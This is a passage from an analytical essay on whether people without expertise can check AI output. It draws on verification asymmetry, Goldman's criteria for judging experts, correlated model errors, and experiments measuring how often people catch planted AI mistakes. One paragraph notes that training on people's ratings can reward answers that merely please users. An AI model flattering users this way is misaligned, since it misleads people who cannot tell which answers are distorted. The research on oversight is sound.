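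Much of the remaining use is by skilled people in their own field, or is too ordinary to need a specialist. Anthropic (2026) found that, within the United States, people use Claude more in places with more knowledge workers. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that people in many kinds of jobs use Microsoft's workplace chatbot for writing and finding information. Most office workers can tell whether an email says what they meant. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found a similar mix of uses in the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, where more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text in a given week. But large shares also used it for legal work, data analysis, and finance or tax.

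### A task beyond the AI, but not the user

A well-known experiment at Boston Consulting Group tested consultants on a business problem, not on work outside their expertise, though people often cite it in arguments about using AI out of one's depth. In May and June 2023, researchers gave 373 of the firm's consultants a case about a clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The consultants had an hour to read interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data, and to recommend which brand the chief executive should invest in. Their performance could affect their bonuses. About 84% of those who worked without AI chose the right brand, compared with between 60% and 70% of those who used GPT-4.

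The researchers designed the case to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, but the results without AI show that it was well within the consultants' abilities. The manager's forecast may be the reverse, a task that a current AI can do well but she cannot judge at all. The experiment shows that a wrong answer from AI can mislead people who know the work, which also happened in a later study where consultants challenged the model's answers. It doesn't show which tasks people choose to give AI, because the researchers chose the task. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might well solve the case.

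### Where the premise fits

The second premise is wrong as a description of AI use in general. A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 20% of use involves work the user could neither do nor properly judge. Claude's estimate of 12% and OpenAI's 16.8% both fall in this range, although they measure different things and neither measures users' ability to check the output. The share of people who sometimes use AI this way is much higher, and may well be a majority.

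The premise that people use AI where they know least fits best when patients, litigants and taxpayers ask AI instead of a professional, and when students use it for material they have only begun to learn. It also fits many employees who take on statistics, programming or contracts, particularly in firms too small to have a specialist. It fits Anthropic's engineers only in part, because they know a good deal about neighbouring specialties. It mostly doesn't fit a lawyer who uses AI to summarise contracts in her own field, or a manager who uses it to draft a campaign brief.

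## What can be checked without knowing the subject

The critics' third premise is that finding an AI's errors takes knowledge that many of its users lack. Whether this is true depends on the task, and often on where in the task the error occurs.

### Why some checks are easy

Someone who has never finished a hard sudoku can check a completed one in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks for the original primes, given only the product. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible.

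These puzzles are easy to check because their rules completely define a correct answer, and the checker can see everything she needs. A diagnosis is harder to check. If a chatbot attributes a woman's tiredness to an underactive thyroid, she can look up the condition and see that it causes tiredness. But so do anaemia, depression and many other conditions. To rule them out, she would need to know what they are and which tests distinguish them, which is most of what a doctor needs to make the diagnosis. Legal strategy can be harder still. A client who takes advice to settle never learns how a trial would have ended, so she cannot compare the two results.

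Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a maths competition with an answer key, and software tests and computer-checked proofs similarly shift work from checking to preparation. But someone who knows the subject has to write the key, and nobody can write one in advance for a forecast of next quarter's sales.

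Omissions are also hard to catch, because the checker has to think of what is missing. If an AI report on the television market contains forty true sentences but leaves out a new import tariff, the marketing manager could verify all forty and still miss the problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, which are better at judging whether a given answer is acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers.

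In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that in university mathematics, too, some checks are easy but limited in scope, while others take nearly as much competence as doing the work. He concludes that students should delegate to AI only as much as they can independently verify. This rule resembles the flowchart that UNESCO reprinted, but it treats the ability to verify as a matter of degree, which suits tasks like the manager's better than a single yes or no.

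### Is checking generally easier than doing?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about how well people can check work they don't fully understand. They need to know because they expect to rely on AI systems for research that people may not be able to follow fully.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to confirm that a computer chip works than to build it. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Christiano accepts that certifying an arbitrary program as secure is harder than writing a secure one, but he argues that once somebody points out a real security hole, other people can usually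 confirm it easily. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point about ordinary bugs and suggests having an AI point out possible bugs for a person to judge.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. He points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the argument to things in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed them when he bought it because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them.

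Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same trouble, and money does not solve it. His essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who cannot simply buy a cure for cancer. Even if somebody knew how to produce one for a billion dollars, Bezos could not tell that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know how.

Wentworth and Christiano are partly addressing different claims. Wentworth describes Christiano as believing that verification is generally "easy", but a reader replied under the post that Christiano claims only that checking something is usually easier than producing something equally complex. Both could be right about the manager's forecast. If checking it takes a tenth of the statistical knowledge needed to make it, checking is much easier but still beyond a manager who has none.

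Comparisons between producing work and checking it also tend to assume that the same person or AI does both. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard maths problems. They judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. The manager, however, is checking the output of a system that has far more statistical knowledge than she does.

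Christiano advises sending borderline work back and asking for something clearer. This helps when the checker has a specific doubt. But the manager could doubt every page of statistics, and if she sent them all back, she would reject every forecast, including the sound ones. If she returned only the pages that looked odd, she would approve any error that looked normal. Wentworth's argument therefore fits her position better, although Christiano's suggests she could have somebody else find the errors and show them to her.

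### Judging the expert instead of the answer

A *direct check* judges the content itself, by redoing the work or following its reasoning. An *indirect check* uses outside signs, such as whether a cited source exists, whether a test passes or whether independent sources agree. A manager could check an AI's forecast directly by recalculating it, or indirectly by looking at how its earlier forecasts turned out. People who know no medicine use indirect checks to choose their doctors, and they often choose well.

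In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, and some of this evidence is much less useful for judging AI.

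Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot establish. But if she watches two experts debate and one answers every objection while the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies but warns that a well-coached witness can give them too. These signs are nearly worthless with AI, because a chatbot replies quickly and fluently whether or not it is right. The novice can still check *exoteric* statements, which lie outside the expertise. A manager who cannot judge the choice of a random forest can still check a statement that a promotion ran in the second week of March.

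Ten experts who agree provide little more evidence than one if nine are repeating the tenth. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

A second AI's agreement can be much weaker evidence if it tends to repeat the first one's errors. Suppose the manager thinks her forecasting method is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable, and an AI tells her it is suitable. The AI gives that answer for 80% of suitable methods and 20% of unsuitable ones, so its answer multiplies the odds that the method is suitable by 80 ÷ 20, to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, equally reliable AI then gives the same answer. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, the odds quadruple again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it repeats the first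 AI's answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, the odds are multiplied by only 90 ÷ 60, to 6 to 1, or 86%. If it were equally likely to repeat a right answer and a wrong one, the probability would stay at 80%.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement can have some value even when the experts didn't form their views independently. For example, a doctor who always defers to one colleague may have chosen that colleague because she is usually right.

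AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Switching to another company's AI may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used AI models as judges and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Better models won't necessarily fix this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

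Getting the same answer from one AI repeatedly is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which an older model, GPT-4.1, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Disagreement is more useful to a novice. If two AIs give incompatible answers, the manager can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

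**Credentials.** An AI's benchmark scores are its closest equivalent to a degree, and they can help a novice choose a model for questions about law or health. But AI systems are less consistent than a statistician who passed a difficult exam and can almost certainly handle simpler problems, so a high score on exam questions is weak evidence that an AI can analyze 27 weeks of television sales.

A novice can check whether a source has an interest in what it concludes. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Although an AI earns no fee for an optimistic forecast, its developer wants satisfied customers, and training on people's ratings can reward answers that merely please them. A novice can know about this interest and still be unable to tell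 which answers it has distorted. Knowing about it doesn't help her choose between AI systems either, because their developers have much the same interest.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Track records carry over to AI better than the other four kinds of evidence, provided that users see how the AI's answers turn out and the developer hasn't replaced the model in the meantime.

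### When the outcome never becomes clear

Users often do not see how an AI's answers turn out. If a mechanic replaces a part in a car, the owner may never learn whether the old one was faulty, because the car runs either way. Economists call this kind of service a *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A lot of AI advice is similar. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on her tax return and hears nothing from the tax office still does not know whether she paid too much.

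A user's record of how often an AI has been right can also be misleading. Rowe's *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* compares AI with satellite navigation, where a driver soon notices a wrong turn and knows what caused it. A student may get no such signal when an AI answer is wrong. Like Stein, Rowe expects trust to grow as models improve, but adds that the remaining errors are the ones the student is least able to catch, so each one she misses looks like another success. Rowe has no data on students, but the argument applies to anyone who judges an AI's reliability only by the errors they have found.

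### A citation, a translation and a forecast

In many tasks, a non-expert can check some of an AI's answer but not all of it. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer asks an AI to help her recover a deposit, and it quotes a court decision. She can look up the case to check that it exists and contains the quoted words. It is harder for her to tell whether it supports her claim. The words might come from a dissenting judge, which she could notice, or from a passing remark that does not bind later courts, which she could easily miss. A later court may also have overruled the decision. Legal databases flag many such cases, but it can take training to tell whether the flag affects the point she needs.

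A tenant is least able to tell whether the AI has left out a better case. A housing lawyer might name one immediately, but the tenant would have to search without knowing what she was looking for or when to stop.

The hospital clerk who cannot read Vietnamese can check even less of her translated consent form. She can see whether the names, dates and doses match the English, and whether a paragraph is missing. She can also have a different AI translate the Vietnamese back into English. If the result is missing a "not", at least one translation is wrong, but she cannot tell which. A result that matches the original can still hide an error, because the second AI may have turned a garbled sentence into the sensible one a reader would expect. She also cannot tell whether a patient would find the Vietnamese clear. Only someone who reads both languages can establish whether the two versions describe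 the same risks.

The manager knows when the promotions ran, so she can check that the AI has the dates right, and she can compare its sales forecast with sales in the same quarter last year. She can also test the AI by uploading only the first 22 weeks of figures, asking it to forecast the other five, and comparing its answer with what the company sold. The test requires only subtraction, but she has to think of it, and accurate forecasts for five weeks are weak evidence that the forecast for the next thirteen will be accurate.

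A statistician would still have to judge whether the method suits so little data and how large the margin of error is. The program may also contain faults that the manager's comparisons don't reveal, such as matching each week's advertising with the wrong week's sales. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done with AI agents, argues that finding subtle bugs in an experimental pipeline takes the same expertise as building it.

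The manager will learn at the end of the quarter what the company sold, so the forecast is not a pure credence good. But one result proves little, since a rival's price cut can make a sound forecast wrong and a bad forecast can come close by luck. The result also comes too late to guide the company's order of televisions.

### Sixteen researchers at work

These examples assume that the user tries to check. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied when people do so. They watched 16 academic researchers spend half an hour using AI for tasks they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one. The participants thought aloud and answered questions afterwards, and were not told beforehand that the study was about verification. All were working or trainee researchers, but ten had worked on their topic for a year or less, so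 not all were experts in what they were asking about. The study excluded translation tasks, partly because checking a translation depends on fluency in both languages.

What the participants already knew affected whether they checked. They often looked more closely when an answer clashed with something they knew. They checked selected points in summaries of familiar papers, but often accepted summaries of new papers without checking. One admitted accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible, but several others considered checking essential whether or not they knew the topic. This adds to the critics' premise that a person who lacks knowledge may fail to find an error when she looks for it. She may also never look, because nothing makes her doubt the answer.

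When the participants did check, they mostly used indirect methods, with mixed results. One searched Google Scholar for a reference and could not find it, because the AI had made it up. That participant had asked the AI for sources three times and received invented references and the same two partly relevant links. Others found papers whose titles fitted the question, and learned only by opening them that the contents did not support the claim. One participant rejected a paper because the AI tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Another confirmed one quotation and then accepted the next two without checking them.

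Distrusting the tools did not always lead people to check them either. Nine participants said they did not trust the tools but found them useful, and six noticed inaccuracies and carried on, in at least one case because the mistake made no difference to the task. Most of the 16 participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Visani Scozzi and her colleagues also did not measure what share of errors participants caught, so their study shows how checks go wrong but not how often.

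### Four kinds of error

The critics' third premise is too broad because it treats all errors alike. Finding a fabricated source takes patience and access to a database, and a non-expert may have both. The premise is much stronger for unsuitable methods and omissions. An answer can contain all of these errors, so one that passes the easy checks may still fail the hard ones. For example, a tenant can confirm that every cited case exists without learning whether any relevant cases are missing.

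| Type of error | What a non-expert can often do | What usually takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | Search for the source and open it | Very little, if the source should be public |
| Wrong inference | Compare the claim with the source's plain wording, or redo simple arithmetic | Following technical reasoning, such as whether a court's remark is binding |
| Unsuitable method | Compare the result with known outcomes | Recognising that the method does not suit the data or the question |
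| Omission | Compare the answer with a checklist that an expert has written | Knowing what is missing when there is no checklist |

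## Experiments on non-experts looking for AI errors

Researchers can test the critics' third premise directly by giving people AI output with known errors, asking them to use or judge it, and counting the errors they catch. A thorough study would also include correct output, to measure false alarms, and experts, to measure how much difference expertise makes. Few studies do all of this, but several from 2025 and 2026 do part of it.

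### How many errors people catch

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people in the UK to answer four hard questions with help from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. Each had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, questioned the model, then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

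Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

Each participant faced one question that the model had initially got wrong, which gave them 192 chances in total to catch an error. They ended up with the right answer in 72 cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. In only 40 of those cases, or 21% of the 192, did questioning the model expose a contradiction or help the participant work out the answer. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the participant entered the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or learned nothing useful. The overall score of 71% also implies that participants did not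 settle on the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right, which is roughly their false-alarm rate.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven short puzzles to 359 people at a university laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, at random, with a brief explanation either way. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, a catch rate of about 20%, and rejected 7.3% of its right ones.

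People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the AI was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong, so the AI must have misled some people who would otherwise have found the answer. The 20% catch rate applies only to people who chose to ask, and they may have been less sure of the answer than those who didn't.

Programmers did about as well as Recchia's participants. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the six tasks contained a silent *planted error*, a mistake that the researchers had inserted and that the task's automatic checks did not detect. Participants had been warned that those checks covered only basic functions, and they could run their own tests. They fixed 28 of 71 silent errors,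 or 39%.

These catch rates are high enough to be useful, but a company that assumes its reviewers catch nearly all errors would be badly wrong.

### Beating the model without catching its errors

An earlier experiment, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people without the model or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants had gained from cross-examining the model.

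Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the results on the factual questions. Participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

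A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if she never notices an error in the model's output. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on those and on the others. Together they score 30% + (70% × 70%), or 79%, which is nine percentage points higher than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, only one and a half points higher than that model alone.

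The reanalysis does not prove that people did this. They probably sent more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also did not appear in a second set of questions that tested reading comprehension. But if people did do this, it would explain why Recchia's own participants did no better than the model, since they knew very little about the subjects. The marketing manager could likewise correct an AI's promotion dates and accept everything it wrote about random forests. Her corrections would improve the forecast, but they would not show that she had checked the statistics.

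### Whether people lack the knowledge

The coding experiment most directly supports the critics' third premise. Its six beginners fixed 2 of their 12 silent errors, while its seven advanced programmers fixed 8 of their 14. The 23 people in between fixed about 39%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These groups are very small, though, and some errors were much easier to find than others.

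Most people who missed an error had looked for one. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the error. In the other nine, the participant had the evidence but misread it or could not fix the fault.

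Some useful tests required very little programming knowledge. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, and 9 of 12 fixed it. In another task, the program merged back-to-back classes in the same room into one long class, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. The difficulty was in thinking to test this case, since anyone who has used a timetable knows that one class can start when another ends.

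The marketing and sales professionals Virk and Liu surveyed had similar trouble with their own subject. The first survey had ten participants, all graduates with no professional experience of programming or data science. They reviewed eight analyses by Meta's Llama 3.1 and listed any shortcomings. A note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticising them, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment.

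The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at spotting faulty reasoning than omissions. For example, when the AI had to suggest new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one it should have added.

Yet the participants could criticise statistics to some extent. About 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved technical content, though many of these also involved marketing knowledge or general reasoning. Some of the flaws they missed were not technical. For example, the AI had looked for the best mix of prices and advertising only within the range that the company had already tried. All ten participants missed this flaw, although spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious idea for a marketer.

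Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. A manager who knows that people buy televisions before Christmas may not think of it while reading about mean squared error. This counts against lack of expertise as the whole explanation, because she already has the knowledge she needs. However, Virk and Liu did not give the same analyses to statisticians, who might also have overlooked the Christmas effect.

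Their survey also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because every analysis contained at least one flaw. Participants did make some invalid criticisms. One thought the AI should have used more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles required even less specialist knowledge. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anyone who can add can check this, yet participants followed four-fifths of the AI's wrong answers to similar puzzles. People who trusted AI more followed more of them, and people who did well on a short intelligence test followed fewer. For many participants, the problem looks more like automation bias than missing knowledge.

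The third premise therefore explains only some of the failures. Some people lacked the knowledge to find the error, but others had it and did not think to use it. An expert reviewer would help with the lack of knowledge, but might also not think to use what they know.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Because seven minutes with a chatbot allows little checking, Recchia and colleagues ran a second, more demanding experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They earned $17.50 per question, and 39 of them could also earn $15 for each correct answer.

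GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who saw them and did about 16 hours of research each were right 73% to 74% of the time. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers scored 73%. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, but two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the answers did harm.

Participants' own research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the study, quotes some of their explanations. One participant read about a medical condition, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI's wrong answer must be right.

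Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the person looking is better at catching wrong answers. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1, and that research never turns up a contradiction when the answer is right. If a surgeon would find a contradiction for 90% of wrong answers, finding none should raise the odds to 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. If a layperson would find one for only 20% of wrong answers, finding none should raise the odds to 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75 to 1, a probability of 79%. The layperson may still feel just as reassured as the surgeon.

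The medical questions also give some idea of how lay people judge AI medical advice, but they were written cases with two possible answers, and patients rarely face such simple choices. A patient may not know which of her symptoms matter, and she may not consider the right answer. She also has more reason than a freelancer to check the advice carefully, particularly if it frightens her.

A few of the freelancers had professional experience in medicine or law, which made no significant difference to the results. This is only weak evidence against the third premise, because the analysis combined all the topics. Questions about contracts and Lojban would have diluted any advantage a nurse had on questions about surgery.

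Confidence was an equally poor guide in the coding experiment. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent error, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they caught the error. They also spent longer on tasks where they caught the error, though some of that time presumably went on fixing it. A company that asks reviewers to sign that they are confident in an AI's work will therefore not learn much from the signature, and might learn more by asking what they tested.

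### Fewer people admit that they do not know

Guidance like the Canadian government's only works if people recognise what they can't check, and an AI answer seems to make that harder. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or skip each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

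In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, AI reduced accuracy from 27% to 9%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the accuracy and confidence figures together, although they come from different sets of participants.

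In three of the experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. One of these experiments reminded people of the rules before every question. Those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% of all questions right, losing about 6 cents a question on average. People without AI declined 41%, got 27% right and lost about half a cent a question.

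With no AI and no money at stake, participants judged their own ignorance well. Those who rated their confidence were right 28% of the time, close to their average rating of 30. But people without AI were overconfident in a trial of 30 deliberately hard two-choice questions for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Their confidence averaged 64%, while their accuracy averaged 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

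The fall in accuracy to 9% is weak evidence of how AI affects people in general. People who think an AI is usually right will reasonably follow it, and in this case they will nearly always be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

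The drop in that willingness is more relevant to verification mandates. It was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many web search results. A civil servant may decide that she can't judge a question about pensions law, but feel differently once she has read a fluent answer. The Canadian guide's advice that employees consider whether they can judge the answer before they start is therefore sensible.

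### Layouts, opposing arguments and money

If people often fail to use what they know, presenting the AI's explanation differently might help. Virk and Liu tested two formats in their second survey, with 18 new participants. One format divided the explanation into clearly labelled steps. The other also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different type of model. Each participant reviewed four analyses in each format.

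The labelled steps helped most with a simple flaw: the AI had tested only one price. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed this, as did eight of the nine who saw the labelled steps, but only four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. The alternatives were often too technical to evaluate and may have distracted people from the mistake.

The alternatives did seem to help with other tasks. On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though the alternatives did not concern those flaws. Perhaps seeing any alternative reminds people that the AI made a choice. With nine people per format, it is hard to be sure.

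Giving people arguments for both answers was more promising. Half of the participants in Recchia's first experiment could read the model's case for each answer before questioning the model. They scored 73% overall and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. But they were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. This method also suits questions with two possible answers better than an open task like a sales forecast.

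In the second experiment, half of the freelancers received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists did not improve their accuracy. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. As with the answers, the freelancers could not tell which questions were good.

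Money can help when people are able to find the error. In a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment combined the payment with the feedback, so it can't show which one made the difference. The manager could get a bonus for accurate forecasts, but she wouldn't learn until the end of the quarter whether she had earned it.

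Feedback may also have helped in the coding experiment. Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round, saw how well they had done, and then fixed 51% in the second. But practice could explain some of that improvement. Seeing the AI fail also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task where the AI had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed another task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence.

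### Which results should outlast the models

The most serious objection to the coding study and to Virk and Liu's surveys is that their samples are too small to reliably estimate how often programmers or marketers in general catch AI errors. But Shaw and Nave's three experiments had 1,372 participants in total, and Marcoccia's five had more than 3,000. The large and small studies all found that people accept many wrong answers, so this result is unlikely to be due to who took part.

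The larger studies are also more artificial. They tested people on things few jobs depend on, such as trick puzzles and the colour of a football kit, and participants had no reason to be embarrassed about forgetting a detail in a film. The marketing analyses and coding tasks are much closer to real work, though the participants had never seen the company's data and would not be affected by the results. Virk and Liu accept that people might catch more errors in their usual workplace.

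The stakes were also low. One participant in the coding study admitted trying less hard because the tasks did not seem important. Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, as the small payments did in some of these experiments. But Recchia's freelancers could earn $15 for a correct answer and still did no better than the model. Extra effort helps less when people don't know what to look for, and an employee with more at stake may also have less time.

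The experiments may overstate how well people check AI output. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time in Recchia's studies, about half the time in Shaw and Nave's, and nearly always in Marcoccia's. Virk and Liu told their participants to expect mistakes. Office workers mostly see good answers, which may make them less watchful, as Stein argues. If one success is enough to make people less careful, as the coding study suggests, office workers could catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

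Some of the numbers are out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are all far behind current systems, so their scores can't be used to estimate how often an AI is wrong today. One successful method may also be out of date. Many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's errors did so by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect this to work less well on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

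Other findings depend much less on the model. Shaw and Nave chose which of the AI's answers would be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in the code, so those results do not depend on how often a particular model fails. When people read unfamiliar technical material, they overlooked facts they knew. They treated a search that found nothing as confirmation, and they felt confident about work they had not checked well. A better model would make fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason it would make people better at finding the ones that remain.

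## Experiments on experts looking for AI errors

If the manager's company sent every forecast to an analyst, she would know to take the square root of the mean squared error, but she might still miss bad forecasts, because experts can also skim a page or trust a system too much. The benefit of switching to an expert reviewer depends on how many errors experts catch, which several experiments have measured.

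### The same errors, with more and less experience

The cleanest way to measure the benefit of expertise is to show experts and novices the same wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes an experiment of this kind in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct reading 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the most experienced 45.5%, so even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time.

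The coding experiment described earlier found a similar pattern, with much smaller groups of beginners and advanced programmers.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong AI output more often than their seniors do, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, found that junior doctors also gain the most when the AI is right, so keeping AI from trainees would prevent some errors and cause others. The same study says that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they used AI, so they had presumably been missing many of them.

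Subject knowledge matters most for the errors that are hardest to look up. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists reviewed AI answers to questions about academic papers. They noticed that the AI had confused technical concepts. In one comparison of older and newer studies, it gave generic contrasts and left out the main advance in method. A reader new to the field would have had little reason to suspect the omission.

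The same project shows why one expert may not be enough. Together, the subject experts and a software developer listed 49 types of error. Both identified 20, but 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer.

### Teachers with the answers in front of them

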